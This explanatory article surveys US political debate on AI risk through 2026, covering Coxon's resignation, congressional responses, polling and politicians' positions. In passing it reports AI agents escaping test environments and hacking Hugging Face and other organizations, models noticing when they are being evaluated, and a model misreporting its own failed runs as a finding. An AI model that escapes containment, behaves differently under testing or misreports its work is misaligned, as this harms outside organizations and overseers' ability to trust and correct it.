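# AI risk in politics and the dispute over assuming rapid AI progress

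## Background: what is in dispute and who disputes it

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his colleagues publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. But the top Democrat on one committee told Solender, anonymously, that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring Congress such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

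Concern about AI rests partly on what it can do now and partly on what people expect it to do later, and Coxon's warning mixed the two. In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he described models that notice when someone is testing them as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." Other researchers can check that observation. In his resignation posts, he also forecast that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight." A legislator can accept the observation and doubt the forecast. The anonymous Democrat seems to have held roughly that position, since the same lawmaker thought Congress needed a better handle on AI and supported a special committee for it.

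Forecasts like Coxon's depend on the rapid-progress assumption, which is that the abilities of AI will keep growing about as fast as in recent years, or faster. Arguments about ordinary politics often depend on it too. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He takes a doubling time of four months from two studies and concludes that the best models will be 250 times more capable by then. (Eight doublings take 32 months and multiply the starting figure by 256.) Without the doubling, his argument no longer supports the 2028 date. Part of it still holds, because he also lists things AI could already do when he wrote, such as finding holes in secure software better than the best human professionals.

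### The kinds of AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of serious large-scale harm from AI, through misuse, accident, concentrated power or loss of human control. Misuse could mean a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers, or someone with no training in biology getting step-by-step help with a dangerous virus. An accident could happen when people trust a system too much, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) that wipes a city's tax records while tidying a database. McGuire's example of concentrated power is a government that buys its citizens' phone locations, payments and browsing histories from data brokers. Officials could buy this data before but could not read all of it, and AI now lets them do so at trivial cost.

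Loss of control is the risk behind most talk of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report groups loss of control with everyday unreliability under "malfunctions," and puts the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgment, in a "systemic" category. These distinctions can matter in politics, because a senator who speaks of the dangers of AI may mean layoffs while a researcher testifying at the same hearing means human extinction.

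The evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than for others. Fraud, fake intimate images and AI-assisted hacking already have victims. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on records of AI incidents through August 2026, finds that crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems are the risks that show most clearly in real events and use. For risks that depend on future abilities, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modeling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that the systems of their day could not yet cause a loss of control. But their evidence stops in December 2025, and by September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), AI agents had gone rogue and hacked outside systems. Those cases fall well short of the definition, since nobody has suggested that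 people had no way to stop the agents, but they make loss of control less purely theoretical than it was a year earlier.

### Terms that the dispute turns on

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, so which model is "the most capable" depends on the tests one picks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

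Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people. At the end of 2025, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries that was more than half the population, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below a tenth. The technology was equally capable everywhere, but its diffusion differed by a factor of five or more. People who argue about whether AI is "moving fast" are often talking about different things, some about capability as measured by test scores and others about use in the workplace.

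Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A single system could do the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a chemist about as well as they do. Definitions differ, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI." In the field, "jagged" describes a system that does some very hard things well and some easier things badly. Whether a jagged system counts as AGI depends on the definition, so a claim such as "AGI by 2028" carries little information unless the speaker defines AGI.

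Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A system would qualify if it could beat every chess grandmaster, out-argue every trial lawyer, prove theorems that no mathematician can, and plan a military campaign better than any general. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

Since September 2026, the White House has used "Super Intelligence" as another name for AI in general. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traced the new term's legal meaning to an old statute that covers any machine-based system able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward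 goals that people set, which includes spam filters. The term's appearance on a government web page is therefore no evidence that superintelligence has arrived or is near. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence." California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using it too, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to reserve the new term for systems that come close to actual superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to ban superintelligence, and under the White House's definition his ban would apply to AI in general.

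Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which may make progress accelerate. For example, a model might discover a cheaper way to train models, its maker could use that method to train a successor, and the successor could find a better method, until human researchers no longer determine the speed of progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) treats such an AI as hypothetical and gives the prospect of it as Coxon's reason for quitting. Parts of the loop already exist, since AI researchers use AI to write code, but it still depends on people. The rapid-progress assumption can hold without the loop if companies keep adding computing power and improving their methods, but the loop could push growth well beyond recent rates. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow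 or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and they gave AI research by AI as an example of how it might accelerate.

### What AI could do by December 2026

Impressions of AI from 2024 or 2025 are badly out of date. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's newest model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. It can also control robots in tasks for which it had no specific training. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but the public gets Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organizations can apply for Mythos. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, Fable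 5.2 improved so much on earlier models that Mowshowitz took this result alone as proof that it can handle tasks no earlier model could. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own office and research tasks, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one such failure from an earlier round of the same exercise. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

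Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why AI's economic effect trails its test scores. In that round the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, and work at that level goes back for revision. But once a model can do a task well enough, people may hand the task over quickly. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If most tasks follow this pattern, diffusion could look slow for years and then happen in bursts. One research group's experience with charts is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible, and it makes a small economic effect today weaker evidence about the future than it seems.

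### Who takes part

Staff and leaders of AI companies see the newest models before anyone else, which gives their testimony weight, though many have a financial stake in the outcome that makes it less credible. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) collects statements from several of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

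Independent evaluators, such as Epoch AI and the nonprofit METR, test models they did not build. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US center, wrote in September that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

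The academic critics doubt some or all of the forecasts but usually don't deny that AI does harm now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general technologies did, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has published low estimates of its effect on growth. All three contributed to the international report alongside researchers who take very fast progress seriously, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan and Acemoglu as senior advisers.

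Forecasters estimate the probability of future developments and, where possible, check their estimates against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI specialists and superforecasters, who are usually generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. It supplied forecasts of AI capability for the international report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, contributed four scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. Unlike forecasts, these scenarios describe what could happen without estimating how likely each outcome is.

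Among legislators, Lieu and Sanders repeatedly support stronger rules. Two Texas Republicans are also important. Senator Ted Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, and Representative Nathaniel Moran wants AI to flourish and Congress to reduce its risks carefully. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, controls whether bills reach a House vote.

The White House favors fast development and has mostly resisted regulation. In the White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order also directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on security.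 Trump's position is not entirely fixed. In September he denied having any concern about human extinction, but in December he told reporters that AI "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee that covers the subject. Most bills never get past this stage. In the House, the Speaker then decides which of the remaining bills get a floor vote. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, which in practice means support from both parties. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto.

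Bills also fail because time runs out. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. When the warnings came in September 2026, the House had four working days left before the November elections, Solender reported, and Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and nothing broader. Many Democrats were already talking about taking up AI in 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee, a temporary panel on a single subject, but some members disliked the idea because it might take jurisdiction from the standing committees.

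Presidents can act faster by executive order, but an order mainly instructs federal agencies. It cannot give them powers over companies that Congress never granted, and the next president can cancel it. States can pass their own laws, and state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, by McGuire's figures. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. The national AI framework that the White House released in March 2026 focused on preemption and included some federal child safety measures. A new federal AI law could therefore leave companies with fewer obligations than before, if it overrides state rules and adds few of its own.

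## How AI risk reached the agenda of Congress

Congress took up AI risk once before, in 2023, then dropped it. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, were still pressing for a law three years later.

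In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, hosted closed meetings between senators and AI experts, which led to a report but no bill. Jalonick (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reported that Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. After Republicans won the 2024 elections, Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) suggested that lawmakers might put off decisions about the government's AI safety institute because Republicans thought its remit too broad. A year later, Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) noted that Democrats now complained about Republicans' hands-off approach but had done little about AI when they controlled Congress.

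On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that was meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators were more divided than the margin suggests. A compromise on the provision had just collapsed, and once it was going to fail, even Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it. The vote left federal law unchanged, and senators who had refused to block state rules had not agreed on federal ones.

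### 2026 before September

When AI returned as a campaign subject, it was mainly an economic issue. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) described a group of younger Democratic candidates who were making AI part of their pitch in February. Luke Bronin, who was challenging a sitting congressman in Connecticut, talked about jobs, children and taxes that would spread the wealth AI creates.

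In April Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. The headline of Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described alarm in Congress, but the lawmakers quoted in the article were still arguing over preemption. Cruz wanted to override state AI laws, which Democrats opposed. When asked about the prospects for preemption, Cruz said he would see where the votes were.

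Bernie Sanders chaired a 75-minute public panel at the Capitol on April 29 to get his colleagues to talk about the risk of human extinction from AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) covered the event. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined by video. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University also joined by video, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for including scientists from China. Sanders replied, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if President Trump could sit down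 with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could too. The panel had no committee sponsor and did not lead to a bill.

Other members worked less visibly, writing legislation. In June Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) placed it among the "growing ranks" of such frameworks. In July they turned part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) summarized its provisions as audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models.

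That same month, an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also escaped test environments and gained access to outside organizations. Legislators worried about loss of control could now cite real cases.

Staff at the AI companies also issued a joint statement that summer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 467* that about 1,337 people had signed it, including chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing progress.

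In August Sanders wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, demanding that they pause AI development. According to Common Dreams, he cited the escapes at all three companies and a study in the journal *Science* in which researchers had used AI to create new viruses. If they did not act, he wrote, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will." Sanders was in the minority and could not make the Senate act, and there was no sign yet that many colleagues agreed with him.

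### Coxon's resignation and the two weeks after it

Jacob Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday, September 8. Solender reported that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. Giving up the equity made it hard to accuse him of trying to raise the value of his own shares, but his short time there made his warning less credible, since a newcomer sees less than a veteran.

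His former colleagues' replies helped to answer that objection. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic and were more senior than Coxon, confirmed his account of what people there believe. Common Dreams quoted Marks as saying that they carry on because of a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. The replies settled for legislators that Coxon was describing a common view at the company, though they don't show that the forecasts are right.

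It's harder to explain why Congress responded to this episode when it had not responded to the joint statement. Little of what Coxon said was new, but he was much blunter, and he spoke eight weeks before an election and only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The members who responded gave different reasons. In his letter to Senate leaders, Ruben Gallego cited Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. Hawley and Blumenthal instead cited the hacking, as did ten House members who wrote to their leaders on September 16 and also mentioned the warnings from inside the companies. There was probably no single cause, but the sequence fits the explanation that the resignation prompted members to act on evidence the incidents had already provided.

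The first responses came within a day. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune of South Dakota. Thune's involvement mattered most, because as majority leader he decided what reached the Senate floor. People close to the talks called the bill the only realistic chance of passing anything before the elections.

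Solender's "dozens" of members calling for action included a handful of Republicans, but nobody published a full count. Seven Democrats and three Republicans signed the House letter of September 16. According to Representative Lori Trahan's office in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), the signers wanted the House to act at once on existing bills, dozens of which had cleared committees with support from both parties.

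On the same day, Sanders brought senators together with Tegmark, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) described a private, one-hour meeting, though some coverage called it a hearing. Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill about college sports.

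### What leaders did with the remaining days

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said on September 13 that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI safety before its six-week recess, and the president dismissed the danger as a hoax.

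In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, found hope in how Congress behaves after crises. In 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, it passed large bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns with votes from both parties. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because President Biden supported all three bills and the crises behind them had killed people. In September 2026 the president opposed action, and the agents' break-ins had compromised companies' security to some extent and embarrassed them.

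The proposal that gained the most ground was for a committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted the Senate to create a select committee at the start of the next Congress, with members and leaders from both parties and subpoena power. His office quoted him in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* as saying that Congress need not settle experts' disagreements about "timelines or probabilities" before it responds. Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on September 29. In the House, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the effort, and LaCasse relayed a report that Jeffries was open to it.

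A select committee can appeal to people who disagree about the danger of AI. The senior Democrat who doubted Coxon wanted one so that the lawmaker's own staff would not have to spend time learning about AI. Support for the committee is therefore poor evidence of alarm, and it does not commit anyone to a particular law.

Other parts of government acted while Congress waited. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set up outside assessment and auditing of AI. In August the White House had shared the outline of a voluntary security framework with a few companies, and more than two dozen advocates from left and right asked it to publish the details. Hawley prepared a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI and sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. On September 24, members of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, urged Trump to seek coordination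 with China on testing and incident reports during his meeting with Xi.

### Public concern and what voters cared about most

Legislators had reason to think voters would welcome rules on AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Among Republicans 50% were more concerned, as were 51% of Democrats.

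Later figures from Quinnipiac University are consistent with this. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% wanted the country to establish safety guardrails. Newsweek gave no party breakdown, but Republicans make up more than a quarter of American adults, so most Republicans would have wanted guardrails even if the remaining 9% were all Republicans.

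Such a number is less useful to a legislator than it seems. "Guardrails" could mean an incident-reporting form or a ban on superintelligence, and someone who would accept the form may oppose the ban. A general question about safety also doesn't require people to weigh safety against cheaper services or competition with China.

Concern also differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with others. A person can worry about AI and still vote on grocery prices. Foster said that AI was consistently among the top issues, if not the top one, when he talked to voters at home. Sanders said it had become a major campaign issue nationwide. But Foster is known for his work on AI, so the people who seek him out are not a cross-section of the electorate, and Sanders had spent the year trying to make AI an issue. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*,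 judged that AI was "rarely the headline issue" on the campaign trail. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, wrote that Democrats had leaned on skepticism about AI to win. Both can be right, since a party can use a theme often even if it decides few votes.

If voters were very concerned about AI but gave it only modest weight compared with other issues, that would help explain what happened in September. Members of Congress would gain by calling for action, because nearly everyone wanted safeguards, and would risk little by failing to deliver, because few people would vote on the issue. Without a poll from just before the election that asked voters to rank AI against other issues, this explanation is only plausible.

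### Campaign money

Two networks with opposite aims entered the midterms. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light national rules over differing state laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These were initial sums, not the campaign's total spending.

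Their effect on the results is hard to establish. Democrats won in so many places, for so many reasons, that a group could have backed many winners without changing the outcome of any race. Political groups also tend to spend on candidates who already have a good chance.

Money may matter more for what politicians say between elections. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, argued that tech executives fund politicians and then write the rules for their own industry, and he doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it." Some evidence came from Jeffries's office, where a staff member had built an AI program to draft lines for him. Mesa, citing the Washington Sun, described a September memo in which the program recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's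 office said he had not known about the program and never used its material. His public call for urgent action a few days after Coxon's posts gives no sign that donations held him back, though calling for action is easier than proposing a bill.

### After the midterms

On November 3 Democrats won both chambers, which they will control from January. Smith linked the result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days, which suggests investors thought it mattered for AI. AI then became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two contenders, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was acting too slowly (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the next majority leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day, and asked colleagues to consider a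 select committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement. A day later, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to proceed.

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also started on November 19. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides's office, lists 26 other founding members, 19 Democrats and seven Republicans. Three of those Republicans are from Utah. Including the chairs, the caucus has 29 founding members, about one in 15 members of the House. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered the Republican share notable given the White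 House's opposition to regulation.

A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. This one plans to endorse bills, invite experts and brief members after an incident. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed much stronger measures. In early December she called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reported that she also wants a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. The 1946 committee could write legislation and oversee the agency that ran the nuclear program, so a close copy would have real power.

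By early December, Congress had passed none of the major AI safety bills that members promoted in September. Newsweek found bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches still in committee, where they will lapse in January. Congress had not created the proposed select committee either, since its supporters had always aimed for 2027.

The new majority will also face limits. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and 11 to override a veto. Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto would push Congress toward lighter rules. Londono wants lighter rules, but the vote counts support his prediction unless the president changes his mind.

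### Two theories of how issues rise

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, is an influential account of why governments act when they do. It describes three mostly independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think need fixing, often because of a dramatic event. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have been refining, sometimes for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leadership and the national mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people who have been waiting with a proposal try to push it through.

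Much of 2026 fits Kingdon's account. The agents' break-ins and Coxon's resignation supplied the problem, and proposals were ready. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) found that members had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. Lieu and Moran already had a kill-switch bill, and Coxon's warning gave them a new reason to promote it. Political support was missing, since neither the Speaker nor the president wanted a law. Kingdon distinguished subjects that officials take seriously from subjects on which they are about to decide. In September, officials took AI risk seriously but were not about to decide on it. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found roughly the same thing, with more willingness to regulate but no quick path to doing it.

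Kingdon's account explains failure too easily. One can attribute any bill's passage to an open window and any bill's failure to a missing stream. The theory becomes testable only when someone identifies the obstacle in advance, which is possible here. If control of Congress was the main obstacle, AI bills should reach a floor vote in 2027. If they don't, despite available proposals and a friendly majority, the main obstacle was something else, perhaps the veto or disagreement among Democrats about what to pass.

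The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about public attention. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that many issues go through a cycle of five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups care about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and feels confident that something can be done. Next, people realize what a solution would cost, and interest gradually fades. In the last stage, the issue gets only occasional attention for a long time, though institutions created when interest was high often survive.

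The years from 2023 to 2025 fit this pattern closely. Alarm in the spring of 2023 led to forums and a report, then Congress lost interest as worries about burdening the industry grew. The AI safety institute survived with a new name and a narrower mission. But the revival of 2026 went well beyond the occasional return of interest that Downs expected for an old issue. New events caused it, and events such as an AI agent breaking out of a test can happen whether or not the public is interested.

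Three months in, it is unclear whether the second wave will fade. Attention in Congress had not obviously fallen by early December, though the new Congress has yet to argue seriously about costs. Downs thought the cycle most likely when a problem directly hurts only a minority and solving it would threaten benefits that many people enjoy. Loss of control fits that description for now, but lost jobs and higher electricity bills do not, because many voters would feel them every month. Hickenlooper included both in his letter alongside catastrophe. Attention to the economic side of AI could therefore last even if talk of extinction fades. If the rapid-progress assumption is right and capability keeps growing quickly, new incidents are likely to keep renewing the alarm. If capability levels off, Downs's cycle has a better chance of running its course.

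## What politicians of different parties say about AI risk

Two questions describe a politician's position on AI better than party membership does: whether the politician expects AI to become far more capable than it is now, and whether they see grave danger in it. Grave danger here means harm to a whole society, such as extinction, mass job loss, or a few people gaining power over everyone else. The table places people by their public statements. Its lower row combines those who doubt that AI will improve dramatically with those whose arguments don't require it to.

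| | Sees grave danger | Sees little grave danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expects far more capable AI | Bernie Sanders, Ro Khanna, Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon | Donald Trump |
| Doubts it, or argues without it | Marsha Blackburn, Nathaniel Moran | JD Vance, David Sacks, the senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong |

Politicians seldom make explicit forecasts, so most of these placements are inferences from the reasons they give for a policy. Anna Paulina Luna is left out because her words fit more than one cell. She wanted a special session of Congress on AI and "what the future of the U.S. looks like," as Solender quoted her. She evidently expects large changes, but it's unclear from the post whether she fears them.

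### Great capability and grave danger

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed, Sanders asks six times how the country can "rush forward" with AI, citing in turn jobs, friendship, privacy, democracy, electricity and water, and extinction. Only the arguments about jobs and extinction depend much on AI getting better. Someone who expected progress to stop tomorrow could accept the other four, since teenagers already use AI companions, deepfakes already circulate, and data centers already draw power.

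Senator Bernie Sanders thinks billionaires are investing in AI to expand their own wealth and power. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a proposal to halt the construction of new data centers until strong national safeguards exist. A halt would address present complaints, such as electricity bills, and would also slow the growth of computing power that future systems need, so Sanders can cite both current harms and future risks in arguing for it.

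Senator Sanders goes further on superintelligence. In May 2026, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* asked Trump and Xi to make progress toward a treaty banning it. The statement defines superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human that can operate independently "beyond our control." Most people would want to ban something that fits that definition, since it includes the loss of control. The disagreement is over whether a mind smarter than any human would escape control, and the definition assumes that it would.

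Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, shares Sanders's expectations and concerns about AI but disagrees with him about whether to slow it down. At a Stanford University event that Gambino reported on in *'Slow this thing down'*, Sanders called this the "most dangerous moment in the modern history of this country," and Khanna warned of a new gilded age run by tech billionaires. But Khanna opposes a halt to data centers and wants to "steer" AI instead, with more renewable energy and less waste of water. He also offered seven principles meant to stop a small group from capturing the wealth AI creates.

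Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, agrees with much of Sanders's diagnosis, drawing on Christianity and populism. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he repeated an AI executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He also said that AI, as it was developing, only entrenched the power of the world's most powerful people (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5*, 2025). UnHerd (2025) quoted his warning of "a new kind of caste system."

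In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) writes about jobs, data centers and children, and doesn't mention extinction. He considers "your child's bedroom" the most dangerous frontier of AI, and cites the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Despite the title, he warns about people losing control to Silicon Valley rather than to runaway machines, and he ends with C.S. Lewis's argument that the conquest of nature turns into the conquest of some men by others. In Compact's February 2026 interview, *We must bend AI to serve the good*, he left the technical and national security risks to the experts in the room and named the replacement of workers as his own top concern.

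Hawley therefore belongs beside Sanders in the table, but because of a different danger from the one that made Coxon resign. His concern about jobs depends on AI being good enough to do most office work, while his concern about chatbots already applies to those of 2025.

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now the host of a popular right-wing show, told Axios in May 2025 that AI would eviscerate the entry-level office jobs people hold in their twenties. That October he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser and disagrees with Bannon on most other political issues, also signed it.

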